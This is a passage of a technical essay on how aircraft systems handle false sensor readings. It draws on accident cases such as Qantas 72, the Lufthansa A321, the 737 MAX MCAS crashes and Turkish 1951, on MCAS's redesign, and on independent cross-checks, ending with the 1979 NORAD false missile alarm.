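One useful clue was that the faulty unit marked its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, though it continued to send its air data as valid. A week after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both halves of a unit if a fault message appeared for the inertial half. It makes sense for reviewers of other systems to be similarly suspicious of a device's other outputs when it reports one as bad. According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle of attack keeps jumping.

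Qantas 72 was the only known case of this kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the units had produced the same type of fault only three times in 128 million hours of operation. The rate of about 3.6 events per 100 million flight hours was within the range that the certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity, but above Airbus's target of fewer than one per billion. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

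The system's long safe record showed that the triggering pattern was rare, but it didn't show that the system could handle it. Airbus knew that brief spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's analysis had not identified repeated, undetected spikes as a possible fault, so nobody tested the triggering pattern. A designer can look for such gaps by feeding the system faults that start, stop and return at moments it may handle badly, particularly just as a timer expires.

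### Lufthansa A321: two frozen vanes against a correct one

Airbus's safety assessment for the A330 and A340 had identified one way that false data could force the nose down: two air data units sending wrong angles of attack at the same time. Airbus estimated the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour, using failure analyses from the units' manufacturers. Those analyses would not necessarily cover ice in the external vanes. Airbus had identified the same scenario for the A320 family, and it happened to a Lufthansa A321 on November 5, 2014.

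The aircraft had taken off from Bilbao, Spain, in rain with 109 people aboard. Airbus concluded that two of the three vanes froze during the climb, at an outside temperature of −35°C, according to the interim report of Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). The flight recorder showed constant angles of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. All three vanes had the same part number and came from the same manufacturer. The manufacturer examined them with investigators present and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage.

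At first the false readings did no harm, because 4.2 and 4.6 degrees are believable angles. But the stall protection's threshold drops as the aircraft flies faster, and as the A321 accelerated, the threshold fell below the frozen reading. At about 31,000 feet, the co-pilot saw something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. This made matters worse, because the protection would have activated only at one degree above the threshold with the autopilot on, but could activate at any angle above it with the autopilot off. The calculated angle was already 0.3 degrees over.

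The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, the co-pilot said the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and leveled off at about 27,000 feet. During the recovery, the computers compared the three vanes and rejected the third, the only one working. None of the rules in the earlier table would have given the correct angle with two vanes frozen at such similar values.

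The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold altitude. The crew found no procedure that fitted, and there was a fault message for vane 3. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the angles and, if necessary, switching off the third air data unit. The crew tried this, but nothing changed. After looking at the values from all three units, the technicians realized that the first two vanes might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit almost an hour after the dive. That left the computers without enough data to run the stall protection, so it shut down and the controls returned to normal.

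The fault message identified the sensor that had been outvoted, and the pilots and technicians initially assumed that sensor was broken. A better message would have shown all three angles and that vane 3 disagreed with the other two. Someone watching the angles for a minute would then have had a good chance of noticing that two of them never changed.

A month later, Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off two of the three units, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory in an emergency order. EASA later superseded that order with *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive on replacing angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family.

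### JetBlue 1230: a suspected fault in the computer

Extra sensors cannot protect against data that goes wrong after the computer has combined their readings. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. According to the US investigators' account, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

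Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). On November 28, regulators in Europe and the United States issued emergency orders. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that EASA required "serviceable" ELACs and warned that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators without a command.

Investigators have established less than the radiation explanation suggests. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the nose dropped for four to five seconds, probably as control passed from one ELAC to the other, before the autopilot corrected it. JetBlue's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second ELAC as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. The NTSB's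 account calls a concern with the ELAC's software design a "possible contributing factor", does not mention radiation, and says the investigation is still in progress.

Passengers have since sued, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a problem when its aircraft switched between ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations could both be true, since corrupted data might cause one computer to fail and hand over to the other. Radiation is a plausible cause, and Airbus took it seriously enough to act on it, but the published evidence does not show that it caused this dive.

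### Checking one quantity against another

A *cross-check* compares a reading with a different quantity that should agree with it. Its advantage over a vote is that the sensors work on different principles, so one cause is less likely to affect them all in a matching way. In flight, the most useful relationship is the lift equation:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

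The first three terms together are the dynamic pressure, which a pitot tube helps to measure. The lift coefficient describes how effectively the wing produces lift. Below the stall, it rises almost in proportion to the angle of attack, measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight, so a computer given the aircraft's weight and the air density can predict the angle of attack from the speed, or the speed from the angle.

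Birgenair's conflicting airspeeds, 327 and about 200 knots, show how large a contradiction this can expose. For the same weight, the slower speed requires a much higher lift coefficient:

(327 ÷ 200)² ≈ 2.7

A working vane would have measured about 2.7 times the angle that the captain's airspeed implied. The climb and any change in speed would alter the figure somewhat, but could not explain a difference that large.

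The same equation can provide a backup airspeed:

speed = √(2 × weight ÷ (air density × wing area × lift coefficient))

Because the estimated speed depends on the square root of the weight, a 10% error in the weight changes the speed by about 5%, or 12 knots at 250 knots. A pilot could use the estimate to decide which of two very different displays to believe, but not to fly a precise approach. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* calls this kind of estimate virtual redundancy and notes that NASA has studied it.

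Carlos Varela, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, began working on such checks after the airspeed indicator failed while he was flying his small Cessna. The reading dropped to a dangerously low value, and the normal response would have been to push the nose down. But his altitude, engine power, wing angle and speed over the ground had not changed, so he concluded that the indicator was wrong.

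His team wrote a program that makes similar comparisons and tested it on data from Air France 447. When the pitot tubes iced over, the airspeed reading fell from 480 knots to 180. GPS showed a ground speed of 490 knots, and weather models gave a tailwind of about 10:

490 − 10 = 480 knots

The program identified the pitot failure and estimated the true airspeed within five seconds. It also detected when the tubes began working again, about 40 seconds after they froze. Comparing the tubes only with each other could not have done this reliably, because at one point in that accident two wrong speeds agreed. The program can also indicate which source is at fault, since errors in the airspeed, GPS and wind data produce different patterns of disagreement. For example, a wrong wind forecast might explain a gap of 30 knots, but hardly one of 300.

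The team also applied the lift equation to Tuninter 1153, which ran out of fuel and ditched in the Mediterranean in 2005, killing 16 of the 39 people aboard. Maintenance workers had installed the wrong fuel gauge, which showed 2,700 kilograms when the tanks held 550. The aircraft was therefore 2,150 kilograms lighter than its crew believed. Varela reports that the program would have detected the error during cruise, early enough for the pilots to turn back or land elsewhere.

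That check has much less margin for error than the one on Air France 447. For an aircraft weighing about 20 tonnes, the missing fuel is around a tenth of the weight. A wing that would normally need an angle of 4 degrees above its zero-lift angle would need about 3.6 without that fuel. A vane that was off by half a degree could hide the missing fuel or raise a false alarm. The program also covers only steady, level flight, whereas the Birgenair and Aeroperú flights were in trouble from the first minutes of the climb. The team tested it on accidents whose causes were already known, which shows that the method can work but not how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary flights.

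A cross-check can also be less independent than it looks. On the Boeing 737, the displayed airspeed is calculated partly from the angle of attack, so a faulty angle-of-attack vane can affect both values when the two are compared. The designer has to trace each input back to its sensor. If the usual airspeed depends on the vane being tested, the check has to use the raw pressure or a speed calculated from GPS and wind instead.

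### Boeing's check on each vane

The 737 has only two angle-of-attack vanes, so its computers cannot resolve a disagreement by majority vote. In the original 737 MAX design, one faulty vane was enough to make the automation push the nose down. The new 737-10 compensates for the lack of a third vane with five monitors that test each vane separately. In principle, these monitors can detect that both vanes have failed together even if their readings agree, which a comparison between the vanes would miss.

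Besides the takeoff checks, one monitor checks for signs of a bird strike. Boeing explains that a collision can twist a vane to a very high angle and cut off the electric current that keeps it free of ice. The alert shows pilots whether the left or right vane is at fault, so they don't have to work through a long checklist. If the monitors miss a fault, pilots can pull a switch to silence a false stick shaker while they work out what is wrong.

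Test pilots flew with simulated vane failures, and the monitors gave the correct indications each time. These tests are stronger evidence than the search of old flight records alone, but Boeing chose the failures in advance. The monitors Boeing describes cover takeoff, the acceleration afterward and bird strikes. None of these clearly matches the Lufthansa failure, in which vanes that had worked normally at takeoff froze at believable angles during the climb. Boeing does not say whether the acceleration or bird-strike monitors would catch it.

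The FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). In early December, Transport Canada expected to approve it within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

Certification also set deadlines for the rest of the MAX fleet. The law, set out in a Federal Register notice (2025), requires an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX that lacks them, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them.

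Until then, airlines may operate updated and older aircraft side by side. If no "AOA FAIL" message appears on an updated 737 MAX, the monitors have found nothing wrong with either vane. Older aircraft do not have this alert, so pilots cannot infer anything about the vanes from its absence. Airlines should make sure that pilots who fly both versions know which one they are in.

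## Limiting automation that acts on one sensor: the 737 MAX

Even good sensor checks miss some false readings, so a designer also has to decide how much the automation may do in response to one. On the original Boeing 737 MAX, the software could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack vane. This happened on three flights in 2018 and 2019. One landed safely, and the other two crashed, killing 346 people.

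### What MCAS was for

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that changed how the aircraft felt to a pilot flying by hand. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft's return to service that near a stall or in hard maneuvers, these engines made the control column lighter to pull than regulations allow. Airliners do not normally fly in those conditions, but the regulations still apply. MCAS made the column heavier by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

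Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. They trim the aircraft by moving the stabilizer itself, which takes the load off the column. The stabilizer has more effect on pitch than the elevators, so if it is far enough out of position, pulling the column all the way back will not hold the nose up.

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed:

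2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds

Only one of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, the computers alternated from flight to flight. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

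Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But using the switches also reset the system. If the angle of attack still read high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command, measured from wherever the stabilizer now stood. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to trim the aircraft fully. A pilot who only tapped them recovered very little and allowed another full command. The cockpit trim scale runs down to 0, which is full nose-down. Starting from 5.5, with a tap worth 0.1 between two full commands, the result is:

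5.5 − 2.5 + 0.1 − 2.5 = 0.6

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down, and pilots might have counted on this cutout. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing's software disabled the cutout whenever MCAS was active.

### A repair that replaced a flagged fault with a silent one

In late October 2018, warning flags kept replacing the speed and altitude on the captain's display of a nearly new Lion Air 737 MAX. The flags came from a fault in the left angle-of-attack sensor, which had a break in its internal wiring. Later tests showed that one of the sensor's circuits stopped working below about 60°C. Engineers spent two days resetting circuit breakers and clearing messages before an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor on October 28.

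The replacement had come off another airline's 737 the year before. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had fitted it with a new vane and recalibrated it. Inside the sensor, two devices called resolvers each measure how far the vane has turned. A technician sets both to read 45 degrees when the vane is at zero. Xtra used a meter with a "relative" mode, which subtracts a stored value from everything it displays. Investigators showed what could happen if someone left that mode on by mistake. With 25 degrees stored, a technician who adjusted a resolver until the meter showed 45 had really set it to:

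45 + 25 = 70 degrees

The sensor passed its final test because the test used the same meter in the same mode. Using the meter this way at the workbench had introduced the same error into both resolvers, so comparing them would have shown nothing wrong, even though they served different computers.

Nobody recovered the sensor from the sea, so this explanation rests on the records and the demonstration. The investigators were confident that the repair had left the sensor miscalibrated, and the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). The sensor's manufacturer has since added a final independent check to its repair manual.

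A test after installation should have caught the error. The recommended test fixture was not available in Denpasar, so the engineer used an alternative method, which involves moving the vane to its upper stop, center and lower stop and reading the angle from a computer at each position. He did not record the values. Investigators later tried this method on a sensor with a known error of about 33 degrees. At the center position, where the reading should have been within 5 degrees of zero, it was −31.9 degrees. An error of 21 degrees would also have been far outside the limit. The engineer gave investigators photographs as evidence of his work, but the ones of the computer's readings came from a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that he had done the test properly.

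The MAX was also supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" if its two angle-of-attack vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. In the delivered software, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which only about 20% of airlines, not including Lion Air, had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

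Boeing argued that the alert gave pilots only supplementary information, and the alert's checklist indeed contained no action for them to take. The alert might have mattered more to the mechanics. After the sensor's first flight, an engineer in Jakarta had only reports that speeds and altitudes disagreed and that a warning light for the control column's artificial feel had come on. He flushed the air-pressure system and cleaned an electrical connector. The troubleshooting guide for disagreeing speeds listed the angle-of-attack sensor fifth of six possible causes, and called for a visual inspection instead of a measurement. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have given him a reason to start with them.

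### How one angle set off several alarms

The false angle spread because several computers used it for different purposes:

| What used the left vane | What the pilots got |
|---|---|
| Stall warning computer | The captain's stick shaker, and a false minimum speed on his display |
| Air data computer, which corrects pressure readings for airflow | Speed and altitude too low on the captain's side, followed by "IAS DISAGREE" and "ALT DISAGREE" |
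| Flight control computer | Nose-down trim from MCAS once the flaps were up |

The errors in speed and altitude were small. Shortly after Lion Air 610 took off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's showed 173. Half a minute later, they showed altitudes of 340 and 570 feet. A difference of only 5 knots for 5 seconds triggers the "IAS DISAGREE" alert. The error in the minimum speed was much larger. At one point the captain's display put the start of the stall warning at about 285 knots. Soon afterward, the red bands for "too slow" and "too fast" met, so his display showed no safe speed.

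None of these alarms indicated a fault in the vane. A pilot who responded to them one at a time faced a possible stall, an airspeed problem, an altimeter problem and a trim problem, each with its own procedure.

### Three flights with the same kind of fault

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 28, 2018 | October 29, 2018 | March 10, 2019 |
| Left vane compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | 59° higher |
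| Trim cutout switches | Used, reversed once, then left off | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed, 189 killed | Crashed, 157 killed |

Lion Air 043, from Denpasar to Jakarta, was the aircraft's first flight with the sensor. The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared both displays with the standby instrument, and concluded that his own display was wrong. He knew the left sensor was new. A third pilot, traveling as a passenger in the cockpit, told him the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated this as a runaway stabilizer and used two switches to cut electric power to the trim motor. When he restored power a few minutes later, the problem returned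 immediately, so he cut it again. The crew trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight.

None of the three checklists that the captain completed included an instruction to land at the nearest airport, and he flew on to Jakarta. In the maintenance log he recorded the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and the warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. A separate safety report mentioned trim "running to the wrong direction", but the airline's safety department acknowledged it only after the next flight had crashed. The next crew therefore never learned that using the cutout switches was the one action that had saved the aircraft.

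That crew took off on Lion Air 610 the following morning, and the stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, and the controller answered 900 feet. As on Aeroperú 603, the figure came from the aircraft's own transponder. Pilots who later reenacted the flight in Boeing's simulator suggested that controllers answer such requests with "Your aircraft is reporting", to make the source clear.

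The captain called for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed 62 seconds after the nose lifted. The first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist and begin reading it. Meanwhile, MCAS had made its first 10-second movement, and the captain had asked for the flaps. With the flaps extended, MCAS could not act. The crew had found a way to stop it by accident, but nothing in front of them explained why it worked. Less than two minutes later, the crew raised the flaps again, and MCAS resumed. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the change.

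Over the next six minutes it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered each movement, usually by holding the switch for several seconds, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Then he asked the first officer to take over. The published excerpts of the recording contain no word to him about the trim that the captain had been putting in. The last minute went as follows:

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | Trim position reached | First officer's pull on the column | His nose-up trim afterward |
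|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds | 1 second, then 4 |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

In total, the software trimmed down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for 10. With the flaps up, his switches also moved the stabilizer at the low rate, while MCAS used the high one. An eight-second automatic movement lowered the trim by 2, and his four-second correction then raised it by about 0.5. By the end he was pulling harder than the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull.

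The FAA concluded, based on the flight that landed, that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures. That was a lot to infer from one crew, especially one with a third pilot watching and a captain who knew about the sensor. In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the runaway stabilizer procedure and to tell pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

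Four months later, the left vane's reading on Ethiopian 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain partly corrected this, and then countered a second movement. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. They reported that the hand-turned trim wheel was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim movements from the electric switches, which means power to the motor was back on. MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

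### What Boeing had assumed about pilots

Before certification, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind the assessment:

- Pilots will readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
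- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, for example by trimming.
- Pilots will follow the emergency steps they have memorized.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, it rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second of four levels: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. "Major" meant a remote chance of an event that could reduce control, leave fewer backup systems or add to the crew's workload. The rating determines how reliable a system has to be. A failure that prevents safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, and a design that depends on one exposed vane would have had great difficulty meeting that standard.

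Boeing also made MCAS more powerful after the first assessment. The version it rated in 2012 could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed but kept the rating, reasoning that high speed was more dangerous and that the limit there had hardly changed. Simulator pilots rated a full false activation at low speed as only minor. That rating may have been fair for a single movement, but on the accident flights MCAS moved the stabilizer repeatedly.

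The NTSB found a flaw in how Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an MCAS fault. Engineers made the simulator's stabilizer move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the likely cause in flight, a false angle of attack reading, which would also set off the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts. Boeing therefore tested how pilots respond to a trim fault alone, but used the result to assess how they would respond to one accompanied by several other alarms.

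The recorded responses were slower than "immediate". On Lion Air 610, the captain first trimmed nose-up about 11 seconds after the first MCAS movement began, and on Ethiopian 302 the delay was about 12 seconds. One hazard Boeing had assessed was equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim.

Three flights are too few to show how much of this delay the extra alarms caused, especially since the crews differed in experience and Lion Air 610's captain had flu. The NTSB's criticism does not depend on that figure, because Boeing relied on a response that it had tested only under easier conditions. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, and regulators and researchers have since re-examined response times.

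In reenactments after the Lion Air crash, pilots found it hard to finish the unreliable-airspeed checklist while repeatedly countering MCAS. After two full MCAS movements with no correction, one pilot described the control column as "too heavy."

### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

Indonesia's investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to several factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists mechanical problems, design and a lack of proper pilot training among the main contributors. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302, published in December 2022, attributed that crash to the design, concluding that MCAS had acted on a false angle-of-attack reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew could not recover.

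The NTSB and the French BEA, which had both taken part in the investigation, published objections to the report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but said the report left out the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their failure to manage engine thrust. The BEA focused on the opening minutes, before MCAS first acted, when the crew already had an active stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings but did not carry out the procedures for either.

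Ethiopia's strongest evidence is the sequence of events on the flight recorder. Without the false activations, the crew would have had nothing to recover from. The crew also identified the trim problem and used the cutout switches well within a minute of the first movement. Boeing had counted on pilots taking this step, and the FAA had emphasized it after Lion Air 610, but the aircraft still crashed.

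The flight recorder data also support the objections. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust, at about 94%, and the aircraft went past its maximum operating speed. Lion Air's checklist for unreliable airspeed called for disconnecting the automatic throttle and setting about 75% with the flaps up. Flying slower would have reduced the air load on the stabilizer and made the hand-turned wheel easier to move, which is why Boeing's revised checklists call for slowing down. The crew could also have used the electric switches to bring the aircraft back into trim before cutting the power. When power returned near the end, they used the switches only briefly. On Lion Air 610, the captain had held off more than 20 activations with longer presses.

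So the crew's actions affected whether the aircraft could recover, and a report that omits them gives airlines less to use in training pilots. This does not weaken the case against the design, because the crew had to choose among several procedures at low altitude during a false stall warning. The NTSB itself had warned in 2019 that such a combination could lead pilots away from the response Boeing expected. "Unrecoverable" is too strong a description of the whole flight, though it may fit the last seconds.

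The agencies also disagreed about why the vane's readings were wrong. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB thought a bird had struck the vane, which would explain a sudden jump to an extreme angle. Whichever explanation is right, an aircraft has to survive both kinds of failure, because both will keep happening.

### The redesign

After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure should not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure. Boeing kept MCAS, because the aircraft still needed it to meet the rules on column force, but restricted it in three ways:

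| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one vane | Compares both, and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Could act again five seconds after the pilot trimmed | Acts once, and not again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
| Had no limit on the total movement from repeated commands | Stops while the pilot can still control pitch with the column alone |

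The comparison would have shut MCAS down on all three flights, because the vanes differed by about 20 degrees or more. The other two restrictions matter if the comparison fails. If the vanes on Lion Air 610 had agreed on the false angle, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only once, by at most 2.5 degrees.

When the vanes differ by less than 5.5 degrees, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current angles and its own previous result. If one vane reads a steady 3 degrees while the other swings between 1 and 7, and the previous result was 3, the middle value stays at 3, whereas an average would swing between 2 and 5.

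Requiring agreement makes MCAS unavailable more often, since a fault in either vane can now shut it down. For a function like this, that is a good trade. As an illustration, suppose that each vane falsely reads high on 10 flights per million, and that 5% of those faults affect both vanes together. False activations then fall from 10 per million flights to:

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per million

Suppose also that each vane is out of action on 10 flights per million, and that the aircraft needs MCAS on 100 flights per million. With one vane, MCAS would be unavailable when needed on about one flight in a billion. With two vanes, if losing either one shuts MCAS down, that rises to about two flights in a billion. The harm from a missing MCAS is also smaller. The control column is lighter to pull than the rules require, but Boeing and the FAA found in tests that the aircraft's basic behavior in a stall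 met the rules with or without the system.

Two weaknesses remain. First, the comparison can't detect two vanes that are wrong by a similar amount, as on the Lufthansa A321. Boeing's later monitors, which test each vane separately, partly address this. Second, if the system detects an electrical failure in one vane, MCAS again relies on a single sensor, the other vane. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because any false activation would still be limited to one command. The second reason is stronger because it holds even when the failures are not independent.

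Boeing also made the "AOA DISAGREE" alert work on every MAX and revised or added eight pilot procedures. The alert now directs pilots to the unreliable-airspeed checklist, so several of the alarms that a bad vane produces lead to the same checklist. Another new monitor has the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands, which guards against a fault inside a computer that comparing the vanes would not reveal.

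### Turkish Airlines 1951: the same weakness ten years earlier

An older model of the 737 had already crashed after its automation acted on a wrong reading from one sensor. On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people aboard. At about 1,950 feet, its left radio altimeter showed −8 feet and marked the value as valid. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from that altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had flagged a fault. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown.

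The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. According to the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated, the idle engines looked normal because the crew had joined the path from above and needed low power at first. A small "RETARD" message on the displays was the main sign that the autothrottle had gone into its landing mode.

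The stick shaker went off at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back to idle while the captain was taking over. By the time the crew had disconnected the autothrottle and applied full power, they were too low to recover, and nine people died.

As with MCAS, the system did not flag the sensor fault, a second sensor gave the correct reading, and the automation undid the pilot's first correction. Boeing had also received earlier reports of autothrottles responding to false heights, and had judged that pilots would have enough warning to step in. It later made the same kind of assumption about the MAX. The aircraft's recorder showed that the fault had occurred on two of its previous eight flights, without an accident. Those landings suggested that crews could cope with the fault, but they were little evidence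 of how crews would respond on an approach where idle power looked normal.

The two systems differed in how hard they were to stop. The crew could disconnect the autothrottle with one press of a button and had a procedure for flying without it, but they did not have enough time. A height of −8 feet was impossible when the other altimeter showed nearly 2,000, so even a loose comparison of the two readings would have kept the engines running.

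### Why neither the pilot nor the software should always win

One response to these accidents is to let the pilot overrule the automation in every case, but this protects people only if the override persists after the pilot releases the controls. The original MCAS already let pilots overrule it with the trim switches, but the software's command returned after they let go.

Giving the automation final authority is no safer. On Qantas 72, the pilots' controls briefly had no effect while the computers responded to a stall that did not exist. But pilots can also misjudge the situation. The Birgenair crew received a correct stall warning and did not act on it in time. A system that lowered the nose based on accurate data might have saved them.

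In *Situation-adaptive autonomy for time-critical takeoff decisions* (2000), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, used a mathematical model to examine whether the pilot or the computer should decide to stop or continue a takeoff when an engine-failure alarm leaves only seconds to choose. Neither was the better choice in every case. It depended on how likely the alarm was to be true and how much time was left. The result comes from a model rather than from flights, and shifting authority between pilot and computer adds the risk that the pilot may not know who has it at a given moment.

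The redesigned MCAS avoids much of that danger by following a simple rule. It can act only while its two vanes agree, and then only once and with a force the pilot can overcome. If the vanes disagree, it shuts off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on for the crew. Other automation can work the same way if the pilot or operator can manage without it. If nobody can, as with an aircraft that is unstable without its computers, the automation cannot safely shut off, so the designer has to provide enough independent sensors to keep it running.

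## Giving the reviewer an independent source

Limits on automation contain the harm from a false reading, but the reviewer still needs an independent source to find out that the reading is wrong. Computers can do part of this checking by comparing one quantity with another, as Varela's program did, and pilots who lose their airspeed readings can fall back on known settings of pitch and thrust. In most other work, the designer has to provide a second source that is quick to consult and make checking it part of the ordinary job.

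### Could one fault falsify both?

Two sources are independent if the same fault could not falsify both. To check this, a designer writes out the two signal chains step by step and looks for anything they share. The radar ground speed that the controller gave Aeroperú 603 was independent of the aircraft's own instruments, but the altitude he read out was not. Independence can also depend on the fault. For example, two thermometers in one pipe are a good check on each other's wiring, but both will mislead if the liquid stops flowing past them.

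A second source must also be able to show something different when the first is wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds and the reviewer looks at another sensor. The odds that the alarm is real then change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the second result if the alarm is real ÷ chance of that result if the alarm is false)

Say that one alarm in 100 is real, and that the second sensor stays quiet in 1% of real events and 99% of false alarms. If it is quiet now, the odds fall from 1 in 99 to:

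(1 ÷ 99) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 1 in 9,800

If the second display takes its data from the same faulty computer, it will match the alarm whether or not the alarm is real. The fraction in brackets is then 1, and the odds do not change. The same is true of a working sensor that cannot detect the event yet, since it will show no sign of the event in either case.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

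NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, collected missile warnings at a computer center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a review by two senators for the Armed Services Committee, describes two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars tracked the missile itself, so few natural events would cause false readings in both.

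NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command center, that center's alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. All four posts also received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, a radar for detecting missiles launched by submarines. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD.

On November 9, 1979, a simulated attack from a computer test got into the live system, and NORAD's screens showed a mass raid. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident to the White House national security adviser. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, because it was designed to resemble a real one. But the satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected nothing, while NORAD's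 display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, and a conference of the command posts rejected the warning in under six minutes.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time before NORAD was confident at eight minutes. By then, some forces had already reacted. Ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Four months later, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators had not been able to reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

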